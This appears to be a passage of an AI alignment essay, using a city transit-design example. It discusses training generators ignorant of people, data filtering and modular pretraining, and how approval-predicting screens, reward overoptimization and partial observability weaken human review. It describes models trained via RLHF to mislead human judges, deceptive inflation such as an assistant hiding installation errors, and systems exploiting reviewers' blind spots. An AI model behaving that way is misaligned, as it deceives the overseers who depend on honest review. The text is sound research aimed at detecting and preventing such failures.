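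He soon wrote that he didn't think this algorithm had succeeded, but was fairly optimistic that some approach could solve the two problems. He left open the possibility of going back to hiding information if the alternatives failed.

### Checking that a system is ignorant

Developers also need a way to tell whether they have kept the information out. One option is the method from Garrabrant's credit-scoring example, which uses a second network, the adversary, to look for the forbidden information.

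A comment on Christiano's post explains why this is difficult when the forbidden subject is people. The test works only if the adversary doesn't already have the information. An applicant's race varies from one application to the next, so an adversary that guesses it correctly must have found it in the network. General facts about people don't vary in this way, so an adversary that reports that reviewers skip appendices may have learned this during its own training.

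Mutual information has the same limitation. If reviewers always skip appendices, their habit is a constant, and a constant has zero mutual information with anything, even a generator that has stored the habit and relies on it. To get a meaningful number, researchers would have to repeat the whole training process in many worlds where people were different. They could instead limit the adversary's time or computing power so that it can't learn about people for itself. But a weak adversary may also miss information that the generator holds in a form that is hard to extract.

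The city could get around this for facts it can vary. It might train 80 small generators, tossing a coin for each to decide whether its training data comes from a department that likes long reports or one that likes short ones. The adversary would learn from 40 of the generators and then guess the coin toss for the other 40. If it were only guessing by luck, it should get about 20 right, and would get 30 or more right only about once in a thousand tests. A result that high would show that the department's tastes had reached the generators. The test can't detect anything both departments share, such as a dislike of bad news.

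### Narrow skill without human text

Some systems have become very capable with almost no information about people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from the rules. AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins and learned mainly from protein sequences and structures measured in laboratories. Neither program needs to predict what a reader will think of its output.

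No broadly capable system in use in 2026 has been kept ignorant of people, since the leading general-purpose models are all first trained on human text. AlphaZero and AlphaFold show that a system ignorant of people can excel at one task with a clear measure of success, but they don't show that such a system can be good at many tasks.

Transit design is somewhere in between. A simulator can score travel times and costs, so a generator could learn much of the job by trial and error. But engineers could easily give it information about people without noticing. A collection of the world's transit systems contains only designs that some authority approved, even though it looks like pure engineering data. A generator trained to imitate them learns what gets approved along with what works.

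The screen's standard format would also reveal what the reviewers check. If it has no entry for late trains, a generator that sees it can learn that nobody will ask about them. The engineers should therefore keep the format away from the generator.

Passenger numbers contain information about people even without any text. For example, a direct line between two districts might take 35 minutes and carry 800 people an hour, while a route with one change takes 30 minutes and carries 200. A system comparing these numbers can infer that many people will give up five minutes to avoid changing trains. This helps in designing a network but is little use for deceiving reviewers. Still, deleting every sentence about what passengers like wouldn't keep the generator ignorant of their preferences.

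### Filtering the training data

A developer who wanted a broader generator could start with ordinary text and remove what it says about people. In the studies below, researchers removed only narrower subjects, mostly ones that could help someone build a weapon.

The largest of these experiments is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and aimed to keep them from gaining knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers used a language model to list technical terms from 24,453 papers on the subject. The stricter version of their filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a classifier in the final stage to keep harmless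 documents that the stricter one would have removed, and it removed 4.96% of the documents in that stage.

The filtered models did no better than chance when the researchers measured the probability they assigned to each possible answer without showing them the alternatives. They lost nothing measurable on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They also resisted as many as 10,000 steps of further training, on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, meant to restore the missing knowledge. This was more than ten times the resistance achieved by the best methods that developers apply after training. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject, but it quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

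If a city buys a general language model and tries to make it forget about people, even harmless further training, such as on transit designs, might bring the knowledge back. Filtering the training data avoids that problem because the model never learns about people, but the developer has to train a new model from scratch.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 Anthropic study found filtering highly effective at removing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

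Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and their filtered models did well when given the summary that contained each answer. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the summaries, but no defence withstood further training combined with summaries. The city would therefore have to control what its generator receives in use as well as in training, because even one email from a reviewer complaining about long appendices could supply the information that filtering had kept out.

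The experiments also show how a test can overstate what a model has learned. On the original multiple-choice test, someone who always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped items that other models could answer without seeing the question. A test of what a generator has learned about people would need similar care, since good guessing could be mistaken for knowledge.

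### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filters miss some of the documents they target and flag some harmless ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that the classifier from O'Brien and colleagues could catch 98% of hazardous biology documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged at that setting were hazardous. A developer who wants to catch nearly all the targeted text therefore has to discard a lot of harmless text.

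*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes an alternative in which the model learns the forbidden subject in a part of the network that developers can delete. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which shows how to adjust every parameter to reduce the model's error. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, depending on the example. Text about biology, for instance, might change only a reserved group of parameters, which developers set to zero after training.

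Shilov and colleagues tested a refined version on a model with 254 million parameters that learned from English Wikipedia. Biology made up 3.7% of the text. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer for it. The method cost about as much as losing 5% or 6% of the computing budget. They then measured how much biology text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one:

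| Method | Training steps to relearn biology | Biology text used (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter that removes biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filter that also removes related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Reserved parameters, then deletion | 350 | 92 million |

Reserved parameters have the advantage that they can absorb unlabelled examples. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, and then deleted the parameters reserved for Spanish. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the labelled examples had made the reserved parameters specialise in Spanish, the unlabelled ones mostly changed those parameters too.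 Less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the other parameters in larger models, although the largest model in this comparison had only 64 million parameters.

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Their method adds a small module for each subject to a shared core. In one experiment, the modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training on text about a subject always changed that subject's module, and changed the core half the time. Developers could then switch modules on or off for different users. The method cost a fifth as much as training five separately filtered models.

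They measured knowledge with a compute ratio:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{training an ordinary model needs to predict the text equally well}}{\text{ordinary model's full training}}$$

A ratio of 1 means nothing is missing, and lower ratios mean more is missing. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, the average ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. With full labels, the two methods gave similar results. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would last through the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and train it on human ratings.

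Measuring how quickly a model relearns a subject partly solves the problem of testing for ignorance, because it needs no adversary. If a model takes as long to learn biology as one that never saw it, the knowledge has probably gone. The test requires a comparison model known to be ignorant. Researchers can make one for biology by filtering the training data, but for people it would be the human-blind system that the city is trying to build.

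### Working out what the data leaves out

A model may also reconstruct a missing subject from the remaining material. The Wikipedia experiment provides some evidence of this. The model whose filter removed only biology did better at biology than the model whose filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The first model had evidently learned some biology from articles with other labels.

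Roland and colleagues found a stronger effect in a small model trained on children's stories. They removed every story in the category "A Deadline or Time Limit". The model still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed 65% of its training. Most of what helps a small model predict one story, such as grammar and common phrases, also helps with every other story, so this result doesn't mean that the model had learned what a deadline is.

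As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, filtered models became less successful at reconstructing technical subjects, and their compute ratios on the removed subjects fell. Roland and colleagues suggest that larger models have already learned general language well, so more of their progress depends on facts found only in the removed documents. The near-chance scores in *Deep Ignorance* also suggest that a model with 6.9 billion parameters can't reconstruct specialist biology from general text.

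A more capable system might manage it, particularly if it could reason at length about the clues or run its own experiments. These studies mostly measured how well models predict text or recall facts, and their models were far smaller than the leading ones of 2026. They therefore provide little evidence about Christiano's worry about systems that keep getting better at working things out.

### Why people are harder to remove than biology

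Filtering worked well for O'Brien and colleagues, but other researchers had disappointing results when they filtered out toxic text. Models trained without toxic or harmful content were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as a laboratory technique, because that knowledge comes from a small number of documents. They expect it to work less well for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, because a model doesn't need precise facts to display them.

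If they are right, much of what a generator could use against its reviewers belongs in the harder category. It is common knowledge that people tire of long documents, trust confident experts and dislike admitting mistakes. Novels and news reports constantly illustrate this, as do bug reports, product reviews and the acknowledgements in physics papers. Even a dry technical article reflects its author's decisions about what readers would find convincing and which objections to answer first.

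Suppose 60% of a training collection as large as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, or 330 billion tokens, reveals something useful about how people think. A filter that caught 98% of that text would miss 6.6 billion tokens, which is 22 times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to restore the biology knowledge that filtering had removed. The filter would also discard well over half of the training data. The 60% is a guess, but even at 10% the filter would miss 1.1 billion tokens, still more than three times as much as O'Brien and colleagues used.

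Reserved parameters would have a similar problem. They worked for biology because knowledge of biology took up only a small part of the network, and the rest could function without it. A model of people is useful for predicting nearly all human text, so the reserved part would have to be very large, and deleting it would damage almost everything else the model can do. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with wanted ones, there may be no way to separate them cleanly.

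A human-blind generator is therefore most realistic if its developers don't start with human text. They could choose what to include, such as physics, engineering standards converted into equations, and simulated traffic, instead of trying to find and remove everything about people. They would still have to check old designs for hidden information about what people approved of, and they would lose the breadth that makes language models useful.

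If the generator is trained on ordinary text, the city could aim only to keep it ignorant of the city's own reviewers. Their habits are precise facts that appear in a few documents, such as committee minutes, past verdicts and internal emails, so a filter could probably keep them out of the training data. The filter couldn't remove what the generator has learned about people in general, which mattered more than personal details in the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

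## What human review is worth after an approval screen

If the city can't be sure that its generator contains no human models, it has to rely more on the reviewers who read the designs that pass the screen. How much the city can learn from their approval depends on how those designs were chosen.

### The audit argument

Kumar and Garrabrant start after the city has run its generator on invented cities and must decide whether to use it on the real one. The designs look good, either because they are good or because the generator has learned what looks good to people. If the generator contains no human model, it can produce a persuasive bad design only by luck, so a good appearance is strong evidence of quality. If it does contain one, the reviewers should expect to be fooled to the extent that good-looking bad designs are easier to produce than good ones.

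A human model could in principle make the opposite mistake and sacrifice appearance for quality. Kumar and Garrabrant reply that people check the results with human judgement, not with an independent measure of what they want. This check catches good designs that look bad, but it misses bad designs that look good. People also don't want to be fooled, and a system that had learned this and acted on it would not exploit their blind spots. But the city would then be trusting the system to have learned that preference correctly, which is the kind of thing the review was supposed to test.

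Kumar and Garrabrant compare using a human model to teaching to the test, with the human model as the past papers and the review as the exam. But removing the human model doesn't make the review fully independent. Suppose the reviewers reject a design because its central interchange looks cramped. Engineers debug the generator, and its next design has an interchange that looks spacious but may still jam. Over many rounds, debugging favours versions of the generator whose faults the reviewers don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They consider it weaker than in-loop optimisation, where the system itself searches for outputs its human model predicts people will like, because the in-loop search happens far more often. An approval screen falls between the two because it is outside the generator but can compare thousands of designs before a person reads one.

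### Bayes' rule and the transit designs

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a design is good (G) once reviewers have decided that it looks good (L):

$$P(G \mid L) = \frac{P(L \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(L \mid G)\,P(G) + P(L \mid \text{bad})\,P(\text{bad})}$$

Suppose 30% of designs are good, and that 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones look good to reviewers. The probability that a design that looks good is good is then 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. Now suppose that selecting designs for predicted approval raises the two rates to 98% and 80%. The probability falls to 0.294/(0.294 + 0.56), or 34%, so the reviewers' approval raises the city's confidence by only four percentage points, from 30%.

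Almost all of the fall comes from bad designs looking good more often. If they still looked good only 10% of the time, the answer would be 0.81. The example assumes that 30% of the designs the reviewers read are good, as before. That is realistic when selection changes how designs look without changing which designs reach the reviewers. For instance, the generator might write 15 presentations of every design and let the predictor choose one. If each presentation of a bad design has an independent 10% chance of winning approval, and the predictor is always right, about 79% of bad designs will win approval.

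Suppose instead that the screen only discards designs, and that it predicts the reviewers' verdicts perfectly and passes what they would approve. Out of 1,000 designs, it passes 270 good ones and 70 bad ones. The reviewers approve all 340, and 79% of those are good, the same share as without the screen. The screen saves them from reading the other 660, but their review adds no information. If the city cites both the screen and the reviewers in support of a design, it counts the same evidence twice.

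The figure rises if the screen catches faults that the reviewers miss. Suppose the screen passes 80% of good designs and 20% of bad ones, and its mistakes are independent of the reviewers' mistakes. It then passes 240 good designs and 140 bad ones. The reviewers approve 216 of the good designs and 14 of the bad ones, so 94% of the approved designs are good.

| Use of the predictor | Good designs among those read | Bad designs that look good | Good designs among those approved |
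|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% | 79% |
| Chooses how each design looks | 30% | 80% | 34% |
| Discards designs, copying the reviewers exactly | 79% | 100% | 79% |
| Discards designs, with independent mistakes | 63% | 10% | 94% |

The audit argument is therefore strongest against a predictor that influences how designs are made or presented, and weaker against the compromise, in which the generator gets no feedback from the screen and every design is presented in a standard format.

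Debugging can be harmful too. Suppose there are 100 generators with the same rates, so that reviewers approve 27 sound ones and seven unsound ones. Engineers then debug the other 66, of which 63 are unsound. If they remove the fault from half of those 63 and only its visible sign from the other half, and reviewers then approve all 66, the share of approved generators that are sound drops from 79% to about 62%.

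### Mistakes that only the predictor makes

A real predictor also makes mistakes that its judges would not, and strong selection for high scores favours the answers it overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. The stand-in labelled 100,000 pairs of a language model's answers, and they trained predictors with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then selected answers that a predictor scored highly and checked how the stand-in scored them.

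As selection became stronger, the predictor's scores kept rising, but the stand-in's scores rose and then fell. When the researchers picked the best of n answers, the stand-in's score followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence in nats, α sets the initial gain from selection, and β sets how quickly the predictor's errors cancel that gain. The formula was chosen using values of n up to 1,000 and held in tests up to 60,000.

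With invented values of 1 for α and 0.3 for β, R peaks at 0.83 when the city picks the best of about 43 designs. The best of 1,000 scores 0.66, and the best of about 180,000 is no better than a random design. Larger predictors and more training data reduced the damage in the experiments. Training the language model on the predictor's scores, instead of using the scores to pick from the model's answers, also produced a rise and then a fall.

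The earlier example of quality and surface appeal can't explain the fall, because when both follow bell curves and vary independently, quality still rises with the score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues suspect that strong selection picks outputs unlike anything in the predictor's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the predictor might also give high scores to answers that are much too long.

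Methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate predictor, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve for training on a predictor's scores also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging in place of people.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with a stand-in of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

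$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the data can support twice as much divergence, but the achievable gain rises by only about 41%. In the 2022 experiments, predictors with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The few hundred pairs that the city's reviewers could judge might therefore be too few, although a predictor built on a newer language model may need less data.

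Human review is a good defence against these errors, because reviewers can reject a design they dislike even if the predictor scored it highly. Both studies treat the stand-in's judgement as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up therefore leaves out the gap between what people choose and what they want.

### Mistakes that people share

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied that gap with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on a predictor of human judgements. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it, and tried two predictors as the source of its reward. Another model of the same size wrote programs and was rewarded when a program passed the two simplest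 tests for its problem, since people who check programs tend to try a few simple cases. The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and ten student programmers to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten minutes for each program.

Training hardly improved correctness, but it made people more likely to approve the output and to accept wrong answers:

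| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, predictor trained for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general predictor | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns correspond to the rate at which bad designs look good. With the city's other figures unchanged, the results for programs would reduce the chance that an approved design is good from 57% to 45%.

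After the model was trained, the students spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. When models were trained on real correctness instead, their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

Later work casts doubt on part of this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The predictors that supplied the reward never received the passage. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could increase its reward only by sounding right. When they used a newer model, full passages and written reasoning, accuracy rose from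 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human judges.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the predictor because people with little time can't check long documents either. That reasonably describes some reviews, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither choice.

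The question-answering result is therefore weak evidence about well-run training on human feedback. It is better evidence about a screen without access to the facts, such as one whose standard format has no entry for late trains. The result for programs holds up better. The code cut off about a third of the programming problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. Even so, the model learned from its reward, which the compromise forbids. A screen that only discards designs should therefore do less harm.

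### Reviewers who see part of the evidence

Missing information can mislead people even if they reason sensibly about what they see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this case mathematically. Let G be the real value of what a system does, and let G_obs be the value that people expect, on average, after seeing part of it. They can err in two directions:

$$E^{+} = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad E^{-} = \max(0,\ G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

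Ordinary training on human feedback favours the behaviour with the highest G_obs. Lang and colleagues prove that, if this differs from the best behaviour, the system must either make people overestimate it more (deceptive inflation), give up real value so that people underestimate it less (overjustification), or do both. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what people see. In one of their examples, an assistant hides the error messages from a failed software installation. In another, it fills the log with details that the user would prefer not to read, to prove that it did the work.

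For the city, suppose a design is worth 10 if it runs well and 2 if its interchange jams, and the proposal omits the table of delays. Trusting reviewers think there is a 20% chance the omission hides a jam, so they value the design at 8.4. If the interchange does jam, they have overestimated the design by 6.4, and omitting the table has raised their estimate. Suspicious reviewers put the chance at 90% and value the design at 2.8, so they overestimate a design that jams by only 0.8 but underestimate a sound one by 7.2. A generator trained on their approval would score higher by adding an expensive bypass track that the design doesn't need, if the track reassured them.

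Developers can try to correct for what people didn't see. Lang and colleagues gave a learning system an accurate model of people's beliefs in four small simulations where ordinary training had failed. The system then found the best behaviour in three of them, though partly by luck in one. In the fourth, no amount of feedback would have been enough to tell good behaviour from bad. A city that tried this would need to model what its reviewers read and what they assume about the rest. A contractor who wanted to mislead the reviewers would have a strong reason to steal that information.

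### How much a weaker review matters

Rohin Shah agrees that making audits less independent increases the risk, but he thinks this matters far less than building a system that is likely to be aligned. He also expects any useful system to contain some kind of human model, which weakens the case for avoiding human models to keep audits independent.

The Bayes example supports his first point. If better development raises the share of good designs from 30% to 90%, then 92% of approved designs are good even with the weak review, compared with 79% under the strong review when only 30% of designs are good. But with 90% good designs, the strong review would give 99%, and the weak review lets through eight times as many bad designs. The weak review also makes it harder to tell whether development has gone well. Under the strong review, reviewers approve 34% of designs from the poor generator and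 82% from the good one. Under the weak review, they approve 85% and 96%, so a poor generator looks almost as good as a good one.

Readers of the 2019 post suggested, among other ways to keep some independence while still modelling approval, treating human approval as a distorted version of actual preferences and then testing the system with approval that is distorted further. The city could train a predictor on verdicts that reviewers reached in five minutes, let it choose ten designs, and ask other reviewers to spend an afternoon on each. If they find the ten acceptable, the selection has held up despite one kind of distortion. Gao and colleagues ran a similar test with the predictor as the distorted judge, and strong selection failed it.

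Passing the test would be encouraging, but the difference between five minutes' thought and an afternoon's may not resemble the difference between an afternoon's thought and careful reflection. The reader who proposed the test asked for examples of plausible disasters, to show which distortions to try. Another reader suggested a system whose output wins its programmers' approval while giving it control of more resources. Hurried verdicts wouldn't reproduce that distortion, because the system would have created it on purpose.

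Another proposal was to use many predictors that all fit the reviewers' verdicts but generalise from them differently. The city would accept only a design that every predictor rates as acceptable, or it would use half of the predictors to choose a design and the other half to test it. No predictor has to match actual preferences, but whenever a design conflicts with those preferences, at least one predictor must reject it. This method favours acceptable designs over the very best, and the proposer considered that aim safer.

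Wrongly rejecting some good designs is manageable when good designs are plentiful. If a design must pass ten predictors, and each independently rejects 10% of good designs, about 35% of the good designs survive. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which combining predictors reduced over-optimisation. But predictors that learn from the same reviewers' verdicts can miss the flaws that the reviewers miss.

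### Checks that the screen has not learned from

The city can keep some reviewers out of the screen's training. New people alone may not help much, because they may check designs the same way the old ones did. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, wrong programs passed the students' tests even though those tests never appeared in training. The held-out reviewers should use a different method, such as spending a month on the one design the city intends to build. Suppose they pass 95% of good designs and 10% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent of the earlier ones. Their approval would then raise a design's chance of being good from 34% to 83%.

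Physical measurements can also be independent. Engineers could simulate breakdowns and late trains using scenarios drawn at random after the design is final, so that nobody could have adjusted the design to suit them. To test demand, the city could run buses along a proposed route for three months and count the passengers. Transit is a favourable example because many other tasks have no such measurements.

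These checks become less reliable if developers use them to choose between versions of the generator or the screen, because that is outer-loop optimisation again. Gao and colleagues recommend regularly retraining a predictor on fresh human judgements, which lets it correct errors that selection has exposed. The city would have to divide its new verdicts between retraining and auditing, because a verdict used to retrain the screen is no longer independent of it.

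The city can measure the reviewers' error rate as well. Engineers could plant known faults in ten designs, use the predictor to choose how to present each one, and mix them with the real proposals. If the reviewers approve eight of the ten, their approval is worth about as little as in the 0.34 case.

Reviewers should also know how the designs were selected. Emmons and colleagues show that people who know how an assistant chooses what to tell them can form well-calibrated beliefs even when it withholds information, though they will be less certain. A reviewer who knows that a predictor chose the most appealing of 15 presentations has reason to discount the presentation.

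Finally, the city can use the screen as a veto instead of a ranking. Suppose it removes only the 500 designs with the lowest predicted chance of approval, and the reviewers would have rejected all of them. Of the remaining 500, the reviewers would approve 340. If they read ten at random, they will approve about seven, compared with three or four without the screen, and 79% of their approvals will still be correct. A ranking would save them more time, but it would send them the designs with the most extreme scores, where the predictor is least reliable. The veto loses this advantage if people can revise and resubmit rejected designs.
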